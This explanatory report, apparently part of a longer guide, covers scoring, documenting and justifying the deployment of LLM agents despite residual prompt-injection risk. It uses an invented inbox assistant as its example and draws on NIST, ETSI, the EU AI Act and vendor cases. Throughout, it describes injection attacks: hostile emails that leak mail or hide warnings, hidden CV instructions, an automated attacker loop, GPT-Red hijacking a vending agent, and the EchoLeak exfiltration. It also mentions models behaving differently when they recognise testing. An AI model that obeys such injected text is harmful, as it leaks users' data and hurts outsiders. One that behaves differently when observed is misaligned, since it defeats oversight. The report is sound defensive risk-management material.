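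Security teams often rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. The scorer answers set questions about how the attack works and what it damages, and a formula converts the answers into a score. Version 4.0 appeared in 2023, but many published scores still use version 3.1.

For prompt injection, several of these questions have no clear answer. The table gives version 3.1 base scores for a hostile email that makes the inbox assistant leak private mail. Every row assumes that the attacker needs no account and that the leak is serious but changes nothing in the mailbox.

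| Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Does the victim have to do something? | Does the damage extend beyond the flawed component? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 8.6 |
| No | No | No | 7.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 6.5 |
| Yes | No | No | 5.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5.3 |

A scorer could defend any of these rows. The user has to ask for a summary, but would have done so anyway. The email works only some of the time, but the attacker can send another. The mailbox could count as part of the assistant or as a separate system. The same flaw is rated medium (below 7) or high severity depending on these choices.

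Version 4.0 settles some of these questions by adding a middle category for victims who only use the product normally and by rating damage to other systems separately. But it has no field for the attack success rate, so an email that works once in 100 attempts can get the same score as one that works every time. The base score is also meant to apply to every installation of a product, but the harm from an injection depends on the tools and permissions that each company gives its agent. CVSS lets a company adjust the score for its own environment, which is essential when scoring an agent.

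Microsoft's severity classification for AI flaws is based more directly on consequences. In the 2025 version, an injection that steals another user's data or acts in their name is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click on something. This is easier to apply than CVSS because the reviewer starts from what the attacker gained. Microsoft designed the classification to help decide how urgently to fix flaws in its own products, so it is less suited to estimating how many incidents a customer should expect.

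OWASP is developing a separate scoring system for agents, called AIVSS. The 0.5 draft from 2025 averages a flaw's CVSS score with a second score, also out of 10, for features that can make a flaw in an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. It then adjusts the result for how easily attackers can exploit the flaw. The draft takes into account much of what CVSS leaves out, but averaging in the agent's extra risks can lower the score below the original CVSS score. If a flaw has a CVSS score of 9 and the agent scores 5, the average is 7.

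## What should a record of the remaining risk contain?

Other people will later have to rely on the rating the company gives the inbox assistant's untested routes. An engineer may want to remove a safeguard, or a new director may take over responsibility for the company's email. Both need to know which version the testers attacked, what they didn't test, what the results were and who decided to launch despite the remaining risk.

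### Five documents and their readers

Companies often spread this information over several documents, and someone who reads only one of them can easily misunderstand the risk.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | The company's risk or security team | Managers who compare risks and assign work | A short entry for each known risk |
| Test report | The testers | Engineers, and anyone who wants to repeat the test | The method, settings and results of one round of tests |
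| Acceptance memo | The risk owner | Auditors, and whoever owns the risk next | The decision, the reasons for it and any conditions |
| System card | The model's developer | Customers, researchers and the public | Tests and safeguards of the model |
| Technical file | The provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Regulators and the bodies that assess products | Evidence that the system complies with the law |

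The register entry is the shortest of these, so important details are most easily lost there. Links to the test report and the acceptance memo make it more useful.

The documents also have to describe the same configuration. Suppose the testers finish in September, the developer changes the assistant's system prompt in October, and the director signs the acceptance memo in November. The director has then accepted the risk measured for a version no longer in use. Each document may be correct on its own, so a reader can spot the mistake only if every document names the version it covers.

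If the company relied on a system card, the record should also include the card's date, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have corrected configuration errors in published results.

### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

In Manage 1.4 of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to document the residual risks to "downstream acquirers" of an AI system and to its end users. If a law firm buys the inbox assistant, the firm is the acquirer and its lawyers are the end users. The firm needs to know which attacks the developer tested and which tools it can switch off. A lawyer needs to know that a hostile email can keep an urgent message out of the summary.

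NIST defines residual risk here as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". This definition works only if "unmitigated" includes the part of each risk that remains after safeguards are applied. For example, a classifier that catches most hostile emails mitigates the risk of prompt injection without removing it. If a company then treats prompt injection as mitigated and leaves it out of the sum, its record omits the attacks that the classifier misses.

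Elsewhere in the framework, NIST asks organisations to document how much risk they will tolerate, the likelihood and size of each impact, the test sets and tools they used, and any risks they did not measure. They should also show that the residual risk stays within their tolerance. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of NIST's more practical suggestions by the US privacy group EPIC, adds a database of changes to the system, with the reason for each change and how the organisation tested it. NIST writes that the framework's actions are not a checklist.

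*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is more specific. This standard, EN 304 223, replaced ETSI's earlier specification, TS 104 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can choose whether to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

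| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks | Document security risks and planned mitigations when deciding whether to build the system | Review the threat model regularly |
| Threats the developer can't resolve | Tell the companies that operate the system, which must tell their users | Describe the risk, its possible impact and what the reader can do about it |
| Changes | Keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, and look for new risks when a setting changes | Log changes to the system prompt, and test a major update as if it were a new version |
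| Tests | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent testers, and share the findings with operators |

The requirement to pass on unresolved threats applies to prompt injection because no developer can fully resolve it, so a company that follows the standard has to tell its users about it. But the standard only recommends giving details. A single sentence in the terms of use might be enough to comply, and it wouldn't help a user decide which messages to check.

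ETSI lists indirect prompt injection in its introduction among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but its examples of attacks to include in a threat model are poisoned training data and two techniques for extracting information about that data. A team that copied only these examples would leave out prompt injection.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is also voluntary. NIST has published a table that matches it with the AI Risk Management Framework. The table pairs the framework's item on risks from outside suppliers with the standard's sections on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities. For the inbox assistant, this could mean recording who has to act when a new attack works. The model's developer can retrain it, but only the company can remove the assistant's permission to send mail.

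NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. It plans separate overlays for LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated in October 2026 and lists only a concept paper from 2025 and a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. The company therefore can't yet use an overlay to decide what to record about an email agent.

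### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires some of this documentation by law, but the rules below cover only systems it classes as high-risk. An inbox assistant that summarises and sorts ordinary mail probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if an employer used it to filter job applications, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Prompt injection is a serious concern in recruitment because an applicant could hide an instruction in their CV for the model to rank them first.

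These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The Act also has a grace period for high-risk systems that are on the market before a cut-off date. Their providers don't have to meet the new requirements until they change the design significantly. For an LLM application, the grace period could end when the provider switches to a new model, if that counts as a significant change.

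The central duty is risk management, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the amended text. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as technically feasible. It must then ensure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system overall. For the recruitment tool, the provider would need to judge the residual risk separately for manipulated rankings, leaked applications and the tool as a whole.

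The provider also has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined beforehand. This rule is useful because anyone who chooses the threshold after the test can pick one that the system passes. Suppose the provider decides that hidden text may change the ranking for at most 1% of hostile CVs, and wants 95% confidence. A test with 100 CVs can't show this even if every attack fails, because it takes 299 failed attacks without a single success. But the Act doesn't prescribe a number, so a provider could try to defend a threshold of 10%.

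Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would apply if a hijacked assistant leaked applicants' personal data, but probably not if it leaked the employer's price list, which the risk owner might worry about more. A file that meets the legal requirements may therefore leave out risks that matter to the business.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output by exploiting vulnerabilities. This describes prompt injection well, although the article doesn't use the term. The 2026 amendment also covers products that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If they meet certain conditions in that law, they count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Some of the evidence on prompt injection may then be in documents written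 for the Cyber Resilience Act.

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must compile a technical file before release and keep it up to date. Its *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the architecture, the cybersecurity measures and later changes. The file must also contain test logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, explains in its *Technical documentation guideline* what the file should contain and how to retain it.

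Annex IV has no separate item for what the provider did not test. A provider could accurately document every test it ran with CVs without mentioning that nobody tried hidden text in a scanned image. NIST's voluntary framework is better on this point because it explicitly includes documenting unmeasured risks.

The technical file is for regulators and assessment bodies. Customers get instructions for use, which under *Article 13* must state the system's limitations. The instructions must also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that customers can expect.

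### A complete entry for the inbox assistant

The invented entry below continues the earlier example, in which testers sent the assistant 200 hostile emails. Each row contains information that NIST, ETSI or Annex IV calls for. The AI Act's high-risk rules wouldn't apply to this assistant, but Annex IV is a useful model for the technical details.

| Field | Entry | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Assistant version 2.3, with the exact model version, settings and system prompt in the linked test report. It can read, archive and send mail. | ETSI, Annex IV |
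| Threat model | A stranger who knows the user's address, can send any number of emails and gets no feedback from the assistant | ETSI |
| Routes tested | Body of emails, in plain English text | NIST, Annex IV |
| Routes not tested | Attachments and calendar invitations (both switched off for launch), subject lines, display names, and emails in other languages | NIST |
| Attempts and successes | Forward private mail to an outside address: 0 of 100. Archive an unread warning: 3 of 100. Testers wrote each email in advance and sent it once. | NIST, Annex IV |
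| Safeguards during the test | Classifier for incoming mail: on. Block on unconfirmed addresses: on. In 4 of the 100 forwarding attempts, the model obeyed the email and only the block stopped the message. | NIST, Annex IV |
| Worst credible harm | An attacker hides urgent mail, or uses the user's account to send colleagues private messages or false instructions. | NIST |
| Remaining uncertainty | For similar emails, the true success rate could be as high as 3% for forwarding and 7.6% for archiving (95% upper limits, if the attempts were independent). Nobody tested an attacker who rewrites failed emails. | NIST |
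| Owner | The director responsible for company email, by name | NIST |
| Decision | Launch and accept the risk from emails, including the untested subject lines, display names and languages. Keep attachments and invitations off until someone has tested them. | NIST |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027 | ETSI and NIST, as a regular review |
| Triggers for review | A new model, tool or system prompt, any change to the address block, or a successful attack | ETSI |

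NIST and ETSI ask for regular reviews but don't specifically ask for an expiry date. An expiry date is stricter because permission to operate ends if nobody holds the review.

Suppose a risk register contained only the entry "Prompt injection: low, mitigated." A reader couldn't tell whether "low" refers to likelihood, impact or a combination of the two. "Mitigated" could mean that a safeguard has removed the risk or only reduced it, and the entry doesn't name the safeguard.

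If users complain about the address block, an engineer who has read only the short entry might remove it, assuming that the classifier handles injections. The complete entry shows that four emails got past both the classifier and the model's training, and that only the block kept private mail from leaving the company.

A product manager who wants to switch on attachments would find no objection in the short entry, since it appears to cover all prompt injection. If a user reports that the assistant archived a fraud warning, the security team can't tell from the short entry whether this is a known weakness or a new one. The complete entry shows that testers had already seen this failure in 3 of 100 attempts. The team would also know whom to ask and that the director must review the decision after a successful attack.

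The complete entry takes much longer to write, and a register with 200 entries this long would be hard to use. The company could keep one line in the register and link to a document with the rest. That line could read "archiving attacks worked in 3 of 100 tests; attachments untested and off; review by 1 June", which is hardly longer than many vague entries and far more informative.

### How much should outsiders see?

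A complete record would also help an attacker. The entry above reveals that nobody has tested subject lines, and the test report behind it contains three working attack emails. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked what companies that build agents need the developers of the underlying models to document, which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities, and how the parties could keep shared information secure.

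Some parts of a record would help an attacker much more than others. Anyone can copy the text of an email that worked as an attack, so only the people who need it to repeat the test should have it. A list of untested routes saves an attacker some effort, though some routes are easy to guess, such as the subject line of a message that an email assistant reads. The success rate helps an attacker least, because knowing that 3% of attempts work doesn't show how to write one that does. Buyers can hardly compare products without such figures.

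Keeping a defence's workings secret offers only limited protection. For example, the search program that Nasr and colleagues used against the MELON defence usually succeeded even without information about how MELON worked.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the people at risk to protect themselves. Users who don't know that a hostile email can hide a warning have no reason to check the original messages. A business customer who doesn't know that attachments are untested may switch them on.

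A reasonable compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The engineers and the risk owner need the complete record, including the attack texts. Business customers need the tested configuration, the attack success rates and the untested routes, which can be shared under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Users need only a plain description of what can go wrong and how to check for it.

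This arrangement is compatible with ETSI's standard, which requires the developer to tell users about threats it can't resolve but lets it choose whether to show users its log of changes to the system prompt. ETSI also requires companies to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, so an outsider who finds a working attack knows where to report it privately.

### When the record becomes paperwork

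A common objection to such records is that staff write them for an auditor, then copy last year's entry and change the date, without making the product any safer. The frameworks do little to prevent this. None of them sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attacks, so a company could test its product with five weak attack emails and still produce a tidy record. Annex IV requires a signature on a test report, but this only shows who is responsible for the test, not whether the test was adequate.

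In its January 2026 request, NIST also asked about the "state of practice" for documentation that helps users deploy agents securely, which suggests that even basic facts about current practice were unclear.

Longer forms are unlikely to solve the problem. If an entry takes a day to complete, people will put off updating it, and a long, outdated entry can be worse than a short one because its detail makes it look reliable. The EU's simplified form for smaller companies may therefore do more good than harm, as long as it keeps the information people need to question a decision.

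The test program can automatically record the model version, the settings and the number of successes, which saves time and helps people catch errors like the mislabelled "without thinking" runs. People still have to describe the worst credible harm and explain the decision, since both require judgement.

A record is probably more than paperwork if it has changed something about the product. For the inbox assistant, the list of untested routes led the director to keep attachments and invitations switched off. If no entry in a company's register has delayed a launch, led to a feature being removed or prompted another test, the company is probably keeping the register to satisfy the auditor.

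## How do organisations justify deployment while risk remains?

In the invented record, the director launched the inbox assistant although testers had made it archive an unread warning in 3 of 100 attempts. The record names the person who decided, but the director also needs an argument that the remaining risk is worth taking. Among organisations that have faced this decision with real products, some have refused to deploy, and others have justified deployment in quite different ways.

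### Refusing what a system can't tolerate

Writing for the NCSC, David C says that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for an LLM. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Under this rule, usefulness can't make up for an intolerable risk. Suppose a newspaper wants to use the assistant on an inbox that receives letters from confidential sources. A single leak could expose a source, however many hours the assistant saves. A shop that uses the same assistant for delivery enquiries can probably tolerate an occasional mistake. The rule doesn't define how much risk is intolerable, so each organisation has to set its own limit.

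On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced more specific guidance, written with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest first considering whether a simpler tool could do the job, or whether the task needs doing. They advise organisations that go ahead to start with few permissions, add more as evaluations support it, and withdraw them after failures. Until standards and test methods mature, they recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency.

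Read literally, this guidance rules out the inbox assistant, because private messages are sensitive. The agencies probably don't mean it that strictly. One of their examples of excessive permissions is an email assistant that can write to any inbox, which suggests that access to a single inbox might be acceptable. They also explain how people should approve high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would rarely take. A company could therefore cite the guidance to justify either rejecting the assistant or launching it with tight permissions.

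In December 2025, the analyst firm Gartner wrote in a report that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner was worried not only about prompt injection but also about agents that book the wrong flight, sensitive data that ends up with AI services in the cloud, and employees who let the browser complete their security training. It expected some of these problems to last, so organisations with a low risk tolerance might have to keep the block for longer. Gartner doesn't appear to have published a revision since.

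Javvad Malik of the security firm KnowBe4 objected that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. Anthony Oren, who runs the IT firm Nero Consulting, told IT Brew (2025) that he blocks only what he has to, because a company that doesn't use AI will be "a step behind". Oren is considering the disadvantage of going without the tool, which a rule based only on risk tolerance leaves out.

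### Releasing a product and repairing it quickly

OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, with the agent as a preview for paying users. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed safeguards at the time that included systems for responding rapidly to attacks, a logged-out mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode meant to keep the user in control on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025).

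In December, OpenAI published the post in which it predicted that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved. Its case for running the product anyway is that it can find attacks before criminals do and repair the agent quickly. OpenAI describes a loop with roughly these steps:

1. An LLM writes an injection with a particular goal, such as getting the browser agent to send an email. OpenAI trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack works.
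2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would react and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this to revise the injection, several times if necessary, before it settles on a final version.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist.
4. Staff use the same records to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions it receives.
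5. OpenAI releases the update and looks for attacks on real users, which it can imitate and feed back into the loop.

OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it has a great deal of computing power and can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. It compares prompt injection with online scams and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive rather than impossible.

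The strength of this argument depends on how often OpenAI finds an attack first and how long the repair takes. The December post gives neither figure, nor an attack success rate. OpenAI's later *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-Red, the successor to the Atlas attacker, attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it can outpace outsiders, but it also shows how many weaknesses remained in a model that customers already had. One type of direct injection worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, but users went without that improvement in the months before it arrived.

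OpenAI also relies on its users, advising them to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to do whatever their emails require. When Atlas launched, Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent at all times, though Stuckey published a fuller explanation the next day. Users' attention is a weak basis for a launch, because most of the paid testers in Anthropic's approval study let a dangerous command through.

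### Releasing in stages

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) announced a trial of the company's browser agent with 1,000 subscribers and said that some vulnerabilities had to be fixed before a general release. Anthropic wanted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive, and it blocked the agent from financial sites. By August 2026, Anthropic had opened the agent to every paying customer. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* said that improved defences had given the company enough confidence to do so.

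| Stage | Who could use it | Attack success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 11.2% |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

Willison (2025) called the pilot's 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to see how releasing such an agent could be a good idea. Anthropic had measured that rate in an autonomous mode that it didn't recommend, and by default the agent asked users before taking high-risk actions. Limiting the trial to 1,000 people also capped the total harm.

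Progress looks smoother in the table than it was, because Anthropic changed the test along the way. When it later attacked Opus 4.5 with stronger injections from professional testers, 16.7% succeeded against the best safeguards of November 2025, about twelve times the 1.4% Anthropic had cited when it opened the beta. Other differences between the tests, such as the model's thinking setting, may explain some of the gap, but the beta's users were probably less well protected than the 1.4% suggested.

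Staged release limits the damage from such a mistake and shows the developer how people use the product. It is worse at revealing attacks, because criminals have little reason to target a product with 1,000 users. Seeing few attacks during a pilot therefore doesn't show that there will be few after general release.

Total risk can rise even as the attack success rate falls. The general release reached far more people, and the agent no longer has to ask before each action. By default, a classifier now checks actions before the agent takes them. Business customers can reduce their exposure by limiting the agent to approved sites.

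### From a position to a decision

The director of the inbox assistant could compare the risk with a stated tolerance. Suppose the company will tolerate five hidden warnings a year and expects 100 hostile emails that try to hide one. At the measured rate of 3%, about three would succeed, which is within the tolerance. At the upper 95% confidence limit of 7.6%, seven or eight would succeed, which exceeds it. The company has to decide in advance which rate to compare with its tolerance.

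Weighing costs against benefits can lead to a different conclusion. If the assistant saves $200,000 of staff time a year and each hidden warning costs $5,000, the expected annual loss is $15,000 at the measured rate and $38,000 at the upper limit, both well below the savings. But if a determined attacker succeeds 90% of the time, the loss is $450,000. The launch is therefore worth its cost only if real attackers are not much better than the company's testers.

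British health and safety law sets a stricter test, requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a death in a mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a daily list of everything the assistant has archived would cost $12,000 a year in staff time and prevent $10,000 of harm. The list would fail a simple cost-benefit comparison, but the 1949 test would probably require it.

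A company can apply this test to prompt injection without having to show that the risk is small. It only has to show which further safeguards it considered and why it rejected any of them. However, a serious risk might remain even after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. British safety regulators therefore also use an upper limit, above which they normally consider a risk unacceptable whatever the benefits.

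In US federal agencies, a senior official reviews the evidence about an information system and either formally authorises it to operate, often with conditions, or refuses. This makes clear who answers for the decision, but the official also needs the authority to accept every risk involved. For example, the director responsible for email can reasonably accept the risk of a hidden warning, but the board may need to decide whether to accept the risk of leaked client files.

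### An assurance case for the inbox assistant

An assurance case sets out the whole argument for deployment so that other people can challenge it. The author states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together should establish it, and gives evidence for each. The method comes from safety engineering. Operators of British offshore oil platforms, for example, have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster.

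For the inbox assistant, the main claim might be that until 1 June 2027, hostile emails will cause no more harm than the company has agreed to tolerate. The company might, for example, tolerate no leaks of private mail to outsiders, five hidden warnings a year, and one harmful message to a colleague.

| Supporting claim | Why it should be true | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private mail goes to an unconfirmed address | The mail software checks every recipient, whatever the model outputs | Review of the code; the block stopped all 4 messages that reached it in 100 attempts | The user may confirm the wrong address |
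| Attachments and invitations can't carry an attack | The software doesn't pass them to the model | Review of the code and settings | Someone may switch them on |
| At most five warnings a year are hidden | The classifier and the model's training stop most attacks | 3 of 100 attempts succeeded | Real attackers may send more emails, or better ones |
| At most one harmful message a year goes to a colleague | The classifier and the model's training stop most attacks | **None (weakest link)** | The address block doesn't help, because the user has already confirmed the colleague's address |

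The last claim has the least support because no test tried to make the model write to a colleague. The available evidence points against it. In tests that tried to make the model forward mail to an outside address, it obeyed 4 of 100 emails. If it obeyed requests to write to a colleague equally often, 100 hostile emails a year would lead to about four harmful messages, while the company tolerates one.

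More testing might only confirm the problem. A better remedy is to let the assistant write drafts but not send them. The claim would then depend on the code and on whether users read their drafts, rather than on how well the model resists attacks. The main practical benefit of an assurance case is that it shows which part of the product to change before launch.

The case also wrongly assumes that its four claims cover every serious harm. For instance, none of them covers a hostile email that could make the assistant report a false deadline. An author who wants to launch can easily overlook such a gap, so someone with no stake in the launch should review the case.

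### Is a clean test or a limit on harm enough?

A test in which no attack succeeds justifies a limited, reversible release better than a permanent one. Even a fairly large test with no successful attacks is compatible with a failure rate of a few per cent. Tests also become outdated. In Anthropic's first browser test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without the extra safeguards, and Anthropic retired the test as too easy. In its replacement, 3.8% of the attacks that reached the same model succeeded, again without the extra safeguards. If a single successful attack would be intolerable, as for the newspaper with confidential sources, a clean test can't justify the launch.

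A limit enforced by ordinary software is a stronger argument for deployment, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds, with software that limits how much each customer can get. But a limit per customer doesn't limit the total harm. If the limit is $50 and an attacker controls 10,000 customer accounts, the company could still lose $500,000, so it also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

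Even a firm limit on what an attacker can reach justifies deployment only if the organisation can tolerate the harm possible within that limit. A law firm, for example, could not accept a limit that still gives an attacker access to a mailbox.

### Is the comparison with phishing fair?

Companies let employees read email even though some will fall for phishing, so demanding perfection from an agent may seem inconsistent. OpenAI develops this comparison in the same post, reporting that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people. One attack from 2025 looked like a routine work email and succeeded half the time in testing when the user made one particular request. Filters usually miss such emails because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI therefore recommends giving an agent the controls that would apply to a human employee in the same position.

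That is sound design advice whether agents are easier or harder to fool than people, but the comparison is a weaker reason for accepting the risk. An attacker can rehearse a thousand times on a commercial assistant, which isn't possible with a copy of an employee. An email that works on one copy of the assistant may also work on every other copy at once, whereas employees differ, and the first to become suspicious can warn the others. An agent may also process every message in the inbox, including ones a busy person would delete unread.

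An agent does have some advantages over a human employee. A developer can retrain every copy after an attack and can restrict an agent's permissions more tightly than most employees would accept. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation better than people do, but adds that using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable.

A fair comparison would also estimate how much harm the whole company would suffer with the inbox assistant and without it. The user still reads email and can still fall for phishing, so the assistant gives attackers a second target, which adds risk unless the assistant also protects the user from phishing. The director needs this estimate, and comparing the assistant's failure rate with an employee's doesn't provide it.

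### Who bears the risk?

Some of the people whom an injection could harm have no say in the decision to deploy. If the inbox assistant leaks a client's message, the client suffers, although only the company agreed to the risk. A colleague who acts on a false instruction from the user's account didn't agree to it either. When OpenAI releases a browser agent, its users can at least read the warnings, but the people who write to those users can't opt out of the risk.

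OpenAI demonstrated this kind of harm on a live product when it set GPT-Red against an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut prices and to cancel the order of another customer, who had no part in the attack. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

Agents can also harm outsiders without any attack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it.

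A company's own cost-benefit calculation easily leaves out its clients' losses, because it counts only what the company pays. Formal authorisation in the US government is better in this respect. The authorising official has to consider risks to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency, although this does not mean that those affected have consented to the risks.

Requiring consent from everyone would be impractical, since companies do not ask clients to approve each new recruit, even though employees also mishandle clients' mail. A more workable standard is that outsiders should be no worse off than before the assistant was introduced. The company could also set a lower tolerance for harm to outsiders and decide in advance who will compensate them. The six agencies recommend assigning responsibility for errors and adverse outcomes, which is easier to do before an incident.

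### How many decisions come with reasons?

Few organisations publish their reasons for deploying. Anthropic's posts about its browser agent are among the most informative because they link each wider release to test results and explain why the company initially held back. However, they set no threshold in advance for an acceptable attack success rate. In August 2025, Anthropic wanted the rates "much closer to zero", and both 1.4% and 0.3% meet that goal.

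OpenAI made a more explicit argument for releasing GPT-5.6. It published a numbered list of reasons, including more than 700,000 hours of computing spent on automated searches for jailbreaks. But the list covers misuse of the model for cyberattacks and biological weapons, not prompt injection.

Published refusals are rarer. Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (February 2026) announced a ban covering work computers and private devices on the university's network. The university gave a decision number and cited risks to information security, data protection and legal compliance. Other refusals became known only through the press. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a WIRED report about a Meta executive who told a team to keep the OpenClaw agent off their work laptops or risk losing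 their jobs. The head of a small startup sent employees a similar warning, calling the software "unvetted and high-risk".

OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the Atlas browser's last day, but moved its agent functions into other products and gave no security reason for closing it. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI withdrew the browser because of security risk.

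Companies that decide against deploying an agent have little reason to announce it, and those that deploy one may not want to put in writing how much harm they expected. Most of the detailed public arguments about deployment therefore come from companies that sell the agents.

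## When should a deployment decision be reopened?

The director's decision to launch the inbox assistant expires on 1 June 2027, but the evidence behind it may go out of date much sooner. A test result applies only to the configuration and attacks tested. The developer can change the configuration at any time, and attackers keep changing their attacks.

Even if neither changes, the system may behave unexpectedly in real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, that most tests before release take place in controlled environments. Some models have also recognised that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

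### What each change invalidates

| Change | Evidence it affects | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All attack success rates and usefulness figures | Everything that depends on the model's judgement, with fixed and adaptive attacks |
| New system prompt or setting | Rates measured with the old one | The saved attacks, then an adaptive test if the results get worse or the change is large |
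| New tool | The list of attackers' goals and the worst credible harm | Attacks on every route that try to misuse the tool |
| Wider permissions | The limits on what a hijacked assistant can reach | The code that enforces the limits, and attacks that use the new access |
| New data source | Old results don't cover it | Injections placed in that source |
| Changed or removed safeguard | Rates measured with the old safeguard, and any claim that relied on it | The saved attacks with the old and new versions, then attacks adapted to the new one |
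| New attack technique | The assumption that the tested attacks resemble real ones | The new technique, on every route where an attacker could use it |

Evidence about ordinary software usually stays valid longer than evidence about the model. If the developer switches to a new model, the block on unconfirmed addresses still works, but the 3% success rate for archiving was measured on the old model and may not hold for the new one.

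Replaying the saved emails is a quick first check, but chance could easily explain a small increase in successful attacks, such as from 3 of the 100 archiving attacks before an update to 6 after it. An increase to 12 would be much harder to explain by chance.

A company may not know that something has changed. Anthropic's mislabelled "thinking" results came from a new default in its own API, and a new default can cause errors in a live product too. The company can reduce this risk by requesting an exact model version, where the supplier allows it, and by comparing the settings in its live logs with those in the test report.

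Some changes call for a new decision even if every retest goes well. Suppose the developer gives the assistant a tool for paying invoices. Hostile emails may work no more often than before, but an attacker can now use a successful one to steal money. The director never accepted that risk, so a low success rate isn't enough to approve the change. A small edit to the system prompt probably needs only a note in the record if a replay gives similar results.

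The last row of the table applies even when the company changes nothing. Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" (*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, 2026).

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office software. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the security startup Aim Security found that an attacker could use Copilot to steal a company's data by sending one email. The email contained hidden instructions. When Copilot processed the email, it collected information from internal files and put that information into a request the attacker could observe. The victim didn't have to click anything, and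 Copilot hid the source of the instructions, so the user couldn't trace what had happened.

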